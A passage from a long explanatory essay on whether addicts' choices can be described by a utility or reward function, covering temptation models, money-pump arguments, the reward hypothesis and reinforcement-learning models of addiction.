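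Her preferences seemed to form a cycle because an observer treated her choice of twenty cigarettes over one, made under temptation, as the same kind of preference as her choice to have the packet hidden. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the first is a choice from a set of options, and the second is a choice between sets. A single utility function can still describe her behaviour, but it no longer assigns numbers to amounts of smoking alone. Gul and Pesendorfer say that a standard utility function over consumption can't describe this behaviour.

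The model also describes how addicts use rehabilitation centres. A stay in a centre commits a person to one period without the drug and leaves her less to spend on other things. In an earlier draft, also called *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2004) set out three cases. If rehab is expensive enough, she never goes, and her drug use increases over time. If it is cheap enough, she enters and stays for good. At prices in between, she checks in for one period, relapses, uses more and more, and then checks in again. She also uses more just before she goes in. Using the drug normally makes the next period's temptation harder to resist, but this matters less if she will spend that period in rehab, where she can't get the drug.

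### Do people pay to limit their own choices?

People's willingness to pay for rehab is weak evidence for this model. Treatment centres usually offer more than an absence of drugs, and Becker and Murphy's planner could also pay for help in reducing her stock. A better test would offer people only a restriction.

In a field experiment published in 2019, the economist Frank Schilbach offered cycle-rickshaw drivers in India a choice between payments that depended on arriving sober and payments that did not. Many drivers chose the payments that depended on sobriety, even when the unconditional payments were at least as large. A driver with an ordinary utility function over drink and money would never do this, because he could take the unconditional payment and stay sober anyway. Drivers who received the incentives drank less during the day but not less overall, so the incentives may mainly have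 changed when they drank.

Someone who discounts hyperbolically and knows it would also pay to restrict her later choices, so a demand for commitment does not by itself favour Gul and Pesendorfer's model. The two explanations make different predictions about the light smoker with σ = 3, who would not smoke even if cigarettes were available. In models where a person's present and future selves disagree, such as hyperbolic discounting, a restriction is useful only if it changes what she does. Only Gul and Pesendorfer's model therefore implies that the light smoker would pay to remove the cigarettes.

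They also differ over taxes. Suppose a tax lowers the heavy smoker's commitment utility from smoking from 4 to 1. Resisting is worth 2 to her, as before, so she stops smoking. But the cigarettes still tempt her, so her evening is worth 2 instead of 4. She would oppose the tax and welcome a ban. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi, who assume that smokers' present and future selves disagree, calculated that smokers should vote for a tax of at least $1 a packet to protect their future selves.

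Gul and Pesendorfer cite a 2002 Connecticut poll about a proposed cigarette tax increase of 61 cents a packet. Among smokers, 66 per cent opposed the increase and 32 per cent supported it, while 78 per cent of non-smokers supported it. The smokers in favour may have wanted to reduce the state's budget deficit, which was the main purpose of the tax. The poll is some evidence against Gruber and Köszegi's prediction. But the smokers in Becker and Murphy's model would also oppose a tax that made their cigarettes more expensive, so the poll doesn't show that smokers are struggling with temptation.

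### Does a function that fits describe how addicts decide?

The woman who started smoking during her divorce had to know how unpleasant withdrawal would be, how much she would enjoy smoking in later years, and what cigarettes would cost for the rest of her life. Becker and Murphy's full model requires much more, as the economist Ole Rogeberg explains in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). People would need precise estimates of how each cigarette affects their health, tolerance, and enjoyment of everything from exercise to lunch with colleagues who smoke. They would also have to predict future prices, social norms and regulations, and then work out the best amount to smoke at every moment of their lives.

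Rogeberg accepts the use of mathematics in economics, but he thinks it is absurd to claim that addicts handle feedback and long chains of effects perfectly. He argues that economists value mathematics because even intelligent people are bad at following such effects without it. An economist who models addicts as handling them perfectly therefore assumes a skill that people lack.

He also argues that a theory can reproduce a pattern of drug use without identifying its cause. Models of rational addiction have produced rising, falling, cyclic and even chaotic patterns of consumption, so finding one of these patterns in an addict's drug use is weak evidence that the addict is carrying out a plan.

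A common defence, which goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, is that addicts need only behave as if they had solved the problem. On this view, a theory is good if it predicts well, whatever goes on in people's heads. Rogeberg accepts that an as-if theory can be useful for prediction, but Becker and Murphy also claim to explain addiction and to know that addicts would be unhappier without their drug. Rogeberg borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that an as-if theory of a car would not help a mechanic when the car broke down.

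The difference matters when someone uses the function to decide what is good for an addict. Suppose a second woman makes the same choices as the divorced smoker, but she started because her friends smoked and never thought about quitting. The table of utilities fits her behaviour too, but she did not weigh −10 against −12, so her smoking is no evidence that quitting would make her worse off. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, points out that if addiction is just a kind of rational behaviour, it calls for no more government attention than any other consumption choice. That conclusion depends on how addicts decide as well as on what they consume.

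Others defend the theory as an idealisation. People have imperfect memories and make mistakes, but these may disturb behaviour that is basically rational, much as friction disturbs motion in physics. Rogeberg replies that defenders would then need to show how far such mistakes change the theory's conclusions, and that they have not. Other economists build the mistakes into the model. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004), for example, assumes that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake.

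This objection applies less to Gul and Pesendorfer, because they define addiction by comparing a person's choices with and without commitment and do not rely on a claim about how she reaches them. But they measure her welfare by her choices, and by including the term W(d) in their equation, they assume that she correctly foresees how today's drug use will affect every later temptation. An addict who underestimates future cravings, as Badger's patients seemed to do, would misjudge the value of commitment.

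Rogeberg later gave a limited defence of unrealistic theories. In *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005) argue that a plainly false theory can help economists summarise a set of facts and reason from them, as long as they draw only conclusions that follow from those facts. By this standard, an economist could use Becker and Murphy's function to predict how a tax announcement will affect cigarette sales, but not to argue that smokers are better off smoking.

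Researchers who work on rational addiction also disagree about what the theory has shown. In *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg and Røgeberg (2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to this research. Most considered it a success that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning, but thought the empirical evidence was weak. They disagreed about what kind of evidence would confirm the theory and what it implied for policy.

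## Does describing the options more finely save the utility function or empty it?

Becker and Murphy explain a smoker's changing preferences by making her past smoking an input to the utility function. An observer could instead keep the function unchanged and include her circumstances in the description of each option. "A cigarette after dinner, when she is craving one" and "a cigarette planned this morning" would then be different options, and she could prefer the first to a snack and a snack to the second without contradicting herself. Philosophers use the term "individuation of options" for deciding which differences make two options distinct.

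The same method removes the cycle of the woman with the packet of twenty. If "none" with the packet hidden and "none" with the packet in reach are two options, her preferences are

none (packet hidden) ≻ twenty ≻ one ≻ none (packet in reach),

and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them.

This description can turn out to be wrong. If the ranking is transitive, she must also prefer an evening with the packet hidden to an evening with one cigarette. Her flatmate could test this by offering either to hide the whole packet or to hand over one cigarette and hide the rest. If she takes the single cigarette, an observer could keep the ranking transitive by splitting another option, treating one cigarette with nineteen in reach and one cigarette with nineteen hidden as different options. But an observer who splits an option after every surprising choice will never find a cycle.

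Some finer descriptions are clearly reasonable. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if the options are described only as pieces of fruit. The cycle disappears once the description includes whether the guest has left the host the worse apple, which the guest plainly cares about.

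### A function that fits anything

Without some limit, the same move works on every cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a general recipe. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences become

A (alternative B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (alternative C),

which is an ordinary ranking. The recipe even works for Portmore's smoker, whom the models of addiction could not describe.

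Including the alternative in each option's description always removes the intransitivity, because transitivity restricts someone's choices only when the same option appears in more than one of them. Three options make three pairs, and each option appears in two. When the descriptions include the alternatives, there are six options and each appears in only one pair, so no set of choices among them could be intransitive.

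The extreme case is to treat whole life histories as the options. Let h stand for a complete history of everything a person does, and define

u(h) = 1 if h is the history the person actually lives, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Everyone maximises some function of this form. If a woman smokes fourteen cigarettes on Monday and nine on Tuesday, one such function fits her choices, and if she had smoked ten on Tuesday, a different one would have fitted just as well. Nobody can write down the right function until she has made all her choices.

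One commenter on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* claimed that a utility function can closely model the actions of any computable agent, meaning one whose choices a computer program could reproduce. Another replied that this requires either giving every outcome the same number or attaching extra payoffs to actions instead of outcomes. The first trick is consistent with anything the agent does because it never favours one action over another. The commenter considered the second trick a kind of cheating, but conceded that it is necessary for modelling someone who follows moral rules whatever the consequences.

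The first commenter answered that agents have to assign utilities to actions to choose between them, since they don't yet know the outcomes. The second replied that textbooks start with preferences over outcomes and use these to calculate the expected utility of each action.

Both commenters would assign a number to lighting a cigarette, but they disagreed about what determines it. If the number depends on the pleasure, the price and the damage to the smoker's health, then doubling the price lowers it, and she may smoke less. If an observer assigns a high number only because she lit the cigarette, it can't be used to predict what she will do when the price doubles.

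If an observer may describe the options in unlimited detail, any behaviour is consistent with having a utility function. The argument from addiction then fails, along with every other argument that someone lacks one.

### Is relief from withdrawal a difference of the right kind?

The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This limits how finely options can be described. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, that makes it worse than staying at home when the alternative is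 Rome. Maurice may then treat these as two different outcomes, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. Because the alternative doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn, Broome's rule doesn't allow Herb to split buying Fiat into two options depending on the alternative, so his preferences remain cyclic.

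The rule would also count some effects of wording as inconsistencies. Mamou describes a well-known experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, most people prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 will die. A fine enough description could treat "200 saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes, but under Broome's rule they are the same unless being saved is somehow better than not dying.

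Relief from withdrawal seems to pass the test. A smoker has a reason to value a cigarette more when it ends an hour of discomfort than when she already feels fine. This holds even if her earlier smoking caused the discomfort, just as a hangover is worth curing even if the drinker brought it on. Resisting a packet within reach is also less pleasant than spending an evening with the packet hidden, so the rule allows the split that removed the cycle in the example of the woman with the packet.

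But craving doesn't always change what the drug will do. The heroin patients in Badger's experiment put a higher value on a future dose when they were craving, although it would give them the same relief either way. Broome's rule therefore doesn't allow an observer to treat the dose as two different options, and the patients' preferences still reverse. The rule doesn't help with Portmore's smoker either, because quitting after eight cigarettes brings the same pleasure and damage whether the alternative is quitting after seven or never quitting.

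Other cases are harder to decide. Filipović imagines that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a trip to them. To know whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we first have to know whether it justifies preferring one to the other, which the rule was supposed to settle. The same problem arises for a smoker who craves a cigarette but feels no discomfort. "A cigarette when I crave it" may be a better outcome than "a cigarette when I don't", or it may be the same outcome, which she only wants more.

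Broome's rule is also about what it is rational to prefer, and an observer describing behaviour can't leave out a distinction just because it is irrational to base a preference on it. If Herb reliably avoids Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen, an accurate description of him has to include that.

Mamou suggests a limit on how options can be described. Before anyone applies decision theory, the description must already include everything the person cares about. Maurice can describe his options with or without cowardice, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and he can't switch from one to the other when someone points out a cycle. Filipović objects that this requirement excludes very little. Someone who ranks the same option in two different places usually has a reason, and that reason is then something the person cares about.

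Filipović prefers to describe options coarsely, so that a person could choose the same option whatever else is on offer. The description can include an option's history, so a hundred dollars that someone stole can differ from a hundred dollars received as a gift, but it cannot include what the person turned down. On this view, a cigarette after a day without smoking could differ from a cigarette straight after another one, but "none when the alternative is one" could not differ from "none when the alternative is twenty". Filipović accepts that preferences can therefore be cyclic without being irrational. Anyone who describes options this way would also have to accept that some people have no utility function over them.

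### The money pump

A common argument against cyclic preferences, known as the money pump, is that a trader could exploit them. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, traces it to a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose a smoker has all three preferences in the cycle at breakfast. She holds a voucher for an evening without cigarettes, and a trader offers to exchange it for other vouchers at 10 cents per exchange.

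1. She prefers one cigarette to none, so she pays 10 cents to exchange "none" for "one".
2. She prefers twenty to one, so she pays 10 cents to exchange "one" for "twenty".
3. She prefers none to twenty, so she pays 10 cents to exchange "twenty" for "none".

She now has the voucher she started with and 30 cents less, and the trader can begin again. She hasn't smoked anything, so nicotine can't explain her choices.

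The trader could not exploit the woman with the packet of twenty in this way. At breakfast she still ranks twenty last, so she would pay 10 cents for "one" and refuse to exchange it for "twenty". The trader needs someone like Portmore's smoker, who has cyclic preferences at a single moment.

Even then, the money pump depends on several assumptions. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* sets out some of them. One is that the smoker cares about money and can't get it back for nothing. If she cared only about how much she would smoke that evening, ending up with "none" again would be no worse than never having traded. She loses only because she prefers "none with $10.00" to "none with $9.70". A reply to the post adds that each of her preferences must be strong enough for her to trade despite the fee, and that her past trades must not affect what she wants next.

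The post mainly objects to the assumption that she accepts every trade that improves on what she holds, without thinking about the trades that will follow. Another forum post, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly objects that such a person treats each choice as her last. Choosing this way would also harm people with consistent preferences. Suppose a man prefers being free of cigarettes to smoking, and smoking to withdrawal. If he only made changes that were immediate improvements, he would never quit, because he has to go through withdrawal first.

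Planning ahead protects the smoker if the trader leaves as soon as she refuses an offer. She can use backward induction, working out her last choice first. If she held "twenty", she would exchange it for "none", so accepting the second trade would leave her with "none". She prefers "one", so she pays 10 cents for it and refuses the second trade.

A more persistent trader can still exploit her. Suppose he will make three offers whatever she does, each time offering the option she prefers to the one she holds. She will accept the last offer, since nothing comes after it. Refusing an earlier offer would only leave her one step further back in the cycle at the end. If she accepts all three, she ends with "none" and has paid 30 cents. If she refuses the first, she will accept the other two and end with "twenty", having paid 20 cents. She prefers "none", so she accepts the first offer, although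 she can see that she will pay 30 cents to end up with what she already has. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works this way.

Backward induction also makes the questionable assumption that the smoker would expect to choose rationally later even if she had just chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, offer a pump that avoids this assumption.

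She could also decide at breakfast to refuse every offer, and then keep to that decision. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson defends the argument against this reply, holding that such resolve runs into problems once we spell it out. A smoker who has often resolved to quit and failed also has reason to doubt that she would keep to the plan. "A confusion about preference orderings" raises the separate worry that it is unclear what a person with cyclic preferences should plan for, because no final result is best.

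Describing the options more finely doesn't stop the trades. Suppose the woman with the packet has the consistent ranking that puts "none (packet hidden)" first and "none (packet in reach)" last. Her flatmate has hidden the packet, but a trader puts another on the table. This is her worst option, so she pays for one cigarette, pays again to exchange it for twenty, and then pays to have the packet hidden. The trader can then put another packet on the table. Broome compares exploiting Maurice in this way to stealing something from him and selling it back, which no amount of rationality can prevent. Filipović replies that the trader has no unfair advantage, such as extra knowledge. If people with transitive preferences can also lose money this way, the threat of losing money is no reason to make finely described preferences transitive.

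The argument is also about how people ought to choose, and predicts little about how they actually choose. Filipović cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms of rational choice. The review found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them. This doesn't show that their preferences were free of cycles, since traders like the one with the vouchers are rare.

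### Paying to quit and paying to resume

A woman might pay $200 for a quit-smoking course every January and start buying cigarettes again every March. Her payments alone would not show that her preferences are cyclic, although the pattern looks like a money pump because she keeps paying and returning to where she was.

A commenter on "a confusion about preference orderings" gave the example of someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to exchange shirts every Saturday and Monday. This person gets the shirt they want each time, so nobody is exploiting them. Now suppose that for next Monday they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They hold a ticket for the red shirt, exchange it for a yellow ticket and then a green one, and pay $1 to get the red ticket back. They have spent $1 before wearing any of the shirts, and will still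 wear the red one on Monday.

The woman who quits smoking every January may be like the person who changes shirts at weekends. If she enjoys two months without cigarettes and then enjoys smoking again, she gets something for each payment. A utility function over whole years could rank this pattern above both smoking all year and never smoking.

More likely, her preferences reverse. In January she wants to stop for good, and in March she would rather smoke than abstain. She pays for what she prefers each time, but she would not have paid for the course in January if she had expected to abandon it. Like the man who paid to swap his vouchers back and forth, she loses money even though her preferences don't form a cycle. Gul and Pesendorfer's account of repeated stays in rehab allows a third possibility, that one utility function describes the whole pattern.

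To find out whether her preferences form a true cycle, someone would have to offer her exchanges between plans for the same year, all on one morning before she smokes. If she paid to exchange "quit in January" for "quit in February", "quit in February" for "never quit", and "never quit" for "quit in January", she would be in the same position as the person with the shirt tickets. If she refused one of these exchanges, the money pump would fail, and her yearly payments would need another explanation. It would also help to ask her in January whether she would pay extra for something that stopped her from resuming in March, because someone who simply liked to alternate would turn it down.

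### When does a fitted function say something about a person?

Since some function always fits, we need a way to tell an informative function from one that only restates past choices. A good test is whether it predicts choices the observer did not use to build it. For example, an observer could fit a function to a smoker's choices in the first three weeks of a month and use it to predict her choices in the fourth. The function that assigns 1 to the history she actually lives and 0 to every other would fail this test, because nobody can write it down until the fourth week is over.

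The observer must also be able to apply the descriptions before seeing what she chooses. "A cigarette when she has not smoked for six hours" meets this condition, and so does "a cigarette when she rates her craving above seven out of ten". The methadone patients in Biernacki and colleagues' experiment rated their craving and bid on goods, so an observer could use their craving ratings to predict their bids in a later session. "A cigarette when she wants it enough to smoke it" fails, because the observer can learn whether it applies only by seeing her choice.

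An informative function should also be shorter than a list of the choices it describes. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of ten options. There are 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of choices. Ten options can be ranked in only about 3.6 million ways, so requiring the choices to fit a ranking rules out all but about one in ten million sets. A ranking can be recorded in 22 yes-or-no digits, while a list of the choices takes 45. If the description of each option includes its alternative, there are 90 options instead of ten, every possible set of choices fits some function, and the function is as long as the list.

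Splitting options by craving lies between these extremes. If the observer splits ten options into twenty, ten for when the smoker is craving and ten for when she isn't, the observer needs two rankings instead of one. This is worthwhile if the two rankings predict hundreds of her choices, but not if the observer adds a new condition for each choice that doesn't fit.

Finally, the function should stay the same when prices or the available options change. Becker and Murphy's model can meet this condition because a tax changes what smoking costs but not the smoker's utility function, so economists could test the model with future prices. A function whose options include their alternatives doesn't extend to a longer menu. If it covers "none when the alternative is one" and "none when the alternative is twenty", it assigns no number to "none when both one and twenty are available", so it can't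 predict what she will do when she has all three options.

A rule can meet all these conditions and still produce cycles. Baumann describes Fred, who is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and veal saltimbocca for $6. Fred likes each dish better than the cheaper ones. He hardly notices a difference of $2, but a difference of $4 matters to him. Baumann gives a number to each difference between two dishes rather than to each dish.

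| Change | Gain in taste | Gain from price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. The rule also predicts that this cycle will disappear if the restaurant cuts the price of saltimbocca to $4. Saltimbocca would then cost only $2 more than pizza and no more than spaghetti, so Fred should prefer it to both. Baumann's rule describes Fred's preferences without splitting any of his options, but it is not a utility function, because it assigns numbers to pairs of dishes rather than to individual dishes.

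## Can a single reward signal produce intransitive choices?

A brain or a program can learn from a single reward signal and still choose in cycles, because learning from rewards is different from maximising them. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits will learn to sit, but its behaviour may not maximise biscuits. It may keep sitting after the biscuits stop, and it may never find out that fetching the newspaper would have earned it two biscuits.

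If a smoker's preferences form a cycle, no reward function describes them, but a reward signal may still have taught her to smoke.

### When does a reward function exist?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences it holds for.

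Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some utility function u ranks the gambles by expected utility. The reward for each new event could then be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but working out that amount may require remembering the whole history. They need a fifth condition to get an ordinary reward function r(t), which depends only on the latest step t.

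Let t·A mean that t happens and history A follows. The condition is that each step t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A,

where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)) is the chance of the first history in each gamble.

Suppose γ(t) = 1, where t is an hour in a waiting room, and let A be a concert and B a lecture. One coin toss gives either the wait and then the concert, or the lecture at once. The other gives either the wait and then the lecture, or the concert at once. The condition requires a person to be indifferent between the two tosses, however much she prefers concerts. Both give her an even chance of the concert and an even chance of the wait, so they differ only in which event the wait would delay.

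In terms of utilities, the condition is easier to read:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

An event that comes before both histories can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. If B is an empty history with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, this becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if such an r and γ exist.

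The man who wants to alternate his holidays between the sea and the mountains can meet the first four conditions but not the fifth. He likes a week at either equally, so the gap between them is 0, and no value of γ(t) can turn that into a preference for the mountains after a week at the sea. If each observation also recorded where he last went, a reward function could give him 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat.

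### Which conditions do cycles and reversals break?

A preference cycle breaks transitivity, so no utility function over histories, and therefore no reward function, can represent the preferences. Adding the person's internal state to the history doesn't help. Portmore's smoker always wants one more cigarette before she quits. Even if each plan included how much she would crave a cigarette at every moment, quitting after seven cigarettes would be the same history whether the alternative was quitting after six or after eight, so the cycle would remain.

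Adding internal state does help with the dinner guest, who wants lamb before the meal but not after it. If the history records only what she eats, she breaks the fifth condition in the same way as the man with the holidays. If it also records how hungry she is, a reward function can assign lamb a high reward when she is hungry and a low one when she is full. Becker and Murphy's model of addiction uses the stock of past smoking as the internal state in the same way.

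The man who discounts hyperbolically is harder to describe with a single reward signal. On the day the smaller reward of 40 units arrives, he values it 15 units above the larger one, but ten days earlier he valued it 3.5 units below. If t is the ten-day wait, the fifth condition requires −3.5 = γ(t) × 15, so γ(t) would have to be negative. His preferences are transitive on every day, but they reverse between days, which the condition doesn't allow.

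Recording how impatient he feels doesn't fix this. He will be just as impatient when the 40 units arrive whether we ask him now or ten days earlier, so the two histories stay the same, yet he ranks them differently on different days. In a related argument, Bowling and colleagues treat the passing of time as part of a history becoming certain, and show that someone who obeys the independence condition can't change her ranking of what comes next merely because earlier events have happened.

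The woman with the packet of twenty reverses her preference in a similar way. Adding craving to the history doesn't remove the reversal, because both plans she compared beforehand, stopping at one cigarette and finishing the packet, included the craving that the first cigarette would cause.

It may help to record which cigarettes are within reach. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a smoker ranks one cigarette above twenty only if the other nineteen are out of reach. The one-cigarette evening she wanted beforehand is therefore a different history from the one she turns down later, when all twenty are within reach. Their equation has the form of a reward function in which each period's reward is lower when she has to resist temptation.

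Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the evidence that people's behaviour violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but they distinguish a goal from the behaviour that comes from pursuing it. Their theorem is about which goals rewards can express. A smoker could have a goal that a reward function expresses and still fail to learn the behaviour that would achieve it.

### A learner with a short memory

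Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, describes a learner that can choose in cycles although its only feedback is a single number. In the simplest version, the learner remembers only its last payoff, and repeatedly chooses between two options as follows:

1. Each option has a default strength, equal to its average payoff.
2. The learner adds the payoff it has just received to the strength of the option it has just chosen. The other option keeps its default strength.
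3. If the strengths are now s and s′, it chooses the first option with probability eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ′).
4. It forgets the old payoff, receives a new one and returns to step 2.

Perepelitsa proves that such a learner can have cyclic preferences, where preferring x to y means choosing x more than half the time in the long run. Here is a constructed example with three options.

| Option | Payoff | Average |
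|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 every time | 3 |
| Usually good | 20 nine times in ten, −180 one time in ten | 0 |
| Gamble | 50 or −30, equally often | 10 |

Suppose the learner is choosing between "steady" and "usually good". After it chooses "steady", that option has a strength of 3 + 3 = 6, against 0 for the other, so it almost always chooses "steady" again. After it chooses "usually good", it stays if it has just won 20 and leaves if it has just lost 180. It therefore leaves "usually good" one time in ten, but "steady" only about one time in 400, and spends most of its time on "steady". The same calculation for all three pairs gives these results:

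| First option | Second option | Leaves the first | Leaves the second | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Usually good | 0.2% | 10% | 98% |
| Usually good | Gamble | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| Gamble | Steady | 50% | 98% | 66% |

The learner prefers "steady" to "usually good", "usually good" to "gamble" and "gamble" to "steady". The shares of choices that follow these three preferences add up to 2.47, which is above the limit of 2 for someone who switches at random between consistent rankings. That limit assumes that the mixture of rankings does not depend on which pair is on offer, but here the pair affects which payoffs the learner receives, and so what it remembers.

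If the learner maximised its average payoff, it would choose "gamble" whenever it could. It prefers "usually good" because it forgets the rare loss of 180 as soon as it receives another payoff. A smoker who judged cigarettes only by the most recent one would make a similar mistake, because most cigarettes are pleasant and do no noticeable harm.

An observer who knew the last payoff could calculate the strengths and predict each choice fairly well, so this cycle depends on a changing internal state. Perepelitsa suggests that a person might also run through the learning process mentally before a single choice, or notice how often she chooses each option and follow that pattern. Such a person could then have all three preferences at once, like Portmore's smoker.

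The cycle disappears if the learner has a long enough memory. It then adds an average of many payoffs instead of the last one, so the strengths settle near 20 for "gamble", 6 for "steady" and 0 for "usually good", and its preferences follow that order. Perepelitsa proves mathematically that a single reward signal doesn't guarantee transitive choices, but does not test the model on people, so the result doesn't show that human cycles arise in this way.

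### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Learning can also go wrong if a drug interferes with it. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews theories of this kind, including an influential model Redish published in 2004. The model builds on a reinforcement learning method in which a learner predicts how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. For example, someone who pays for one can from a drinks machine and gets two will be keener to use the machine again. If she gets the one can she expected, she still enjoys the drink but has nothing to learn.

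Let V(S) be the value the learner expects from situation S. If it moves to situation S′ after a delay d and receives a reward R(S′), the prediction error is

δ = γᵈ [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S),

and the learner changes V(S) by ηδ, where η is the learning rate. Wolfram Schultz and his team found that dopamine cells in animals' brains fire in bursts when a reward is a surprise, but not when a cue has already predicted it. Read Montague and colleagues recognised that this is how a signal of prediction error would behave.

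Redish proposed that addictive drugs add to this signal directly, by an amount D:

δ = max { γᵈ [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D(S′), D(S′) }.

The error is therefore never smaller than D, however well the learner predicts what will happen. Suppose food and a drug each give an immediate reward of 10 with nothing to follow, the learning rate is 0.1, and the drug adds 2 to the error. The value of food rises to 10 and stops. When the drug's value reaches 10, the error is still 2, so the value keeps rising by 0.2 with each use. After 50 more uses it is 20, and after another 50 it is 30. (Without the second term in the braces, it would settle at 12.)

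This learner will eventually choose the drug over a meal with a reward of 15, although the drug's reward is only 10, so it no longer maximises the rewards it receives. Its preferences change as it uses the drug, but they are still transitive at any moment because each option has a single value. Redish's model therefore explains how someone could come to prefer a drug to almost everything else, but not how their preferences could form a cycle.

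Redish reports mixed results for the model's predictions. The model predicts two surges of dopamine in experienced users, one at the cue and one from the drug itself. Researchers later observed both surges, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The model also predicts that every further dose makes the drug more valuable. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and made the other deliver smaller doses. The remaining lever should still have gained value under the model, but the results did not fit that prediction.

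Another test used an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so animals should learn about the tone too when the reward is a drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that blocking also occurred with a drug.

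Jaffe and colleagues suspected that the prediction might hold only for the few animals that overvalue the drug. In 2014 they found that all their rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. This fits the observation that only a minority of people who take drugs become addicted. But it narrows the theory after an earlier test had failed, so researchers need an independent way to identify the animals the model applies to.

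Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the idea to programs that learn to play the game Snake. They added a "drug" fruit that could give six times the reward of an ordinary seed but made the snake eight units longer instead of one, and so harder to steer. Programs trained with this fruit earned less reward overall than programs trained with a worthless one.

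However, the drug in this game only gives a large reward. It doesn't produce an error that learning can't cancel. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addiction, but with their settings it requires the drug's reward to be more than 55 times that of a seed. Their results are better evidence that the programs had not learned to play well than that the programs were addicted in Redish's sense.

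### Wanting without liking

Redish's model does not describe what it feels like to take a drug whose value keeps rising. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued in 1993 that addicts can want a drug more and more without liking it any better. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reassesses their theory, which holds that dopamine systems in the brain produce wanting but not the pleasure of getting what one wants. According to the theory, drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, which increases wanting but not liking.

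Researchers can measure wanting and liking separately in rats, because rats make recognisable facial expressions when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Redish reports that Berridge and Robinson found that changing dopamine levels affected how hard rats worked for a reward but not these expressions. Changing the activity of the brain's opioid systems did affect the expressions.

The evidence from people is similar. Holton and Berridge report in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* that patients with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine, find sugar as pleasant as other people do, and that raising people's dopamine levels does not increase the pleasure they report. These findings count against the older view that drugs are addictive because dopamine makes them intensely pleasurable. They do not show how often addicts want a drug they no longer enjoy, and many addicts do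 get pleasure from their drug.

Holton and Berridge also argue that avoiding withdrawal can't be the main motive. Cocaine is highly addictive but has only mild withdrawal symptoms, and heroin users and alcoholics often relapse long after withdrawal is over. People who have been through withdrawal know better than anyone how bad addiction is, yet they are much more likely to take the drug again than people who never started.

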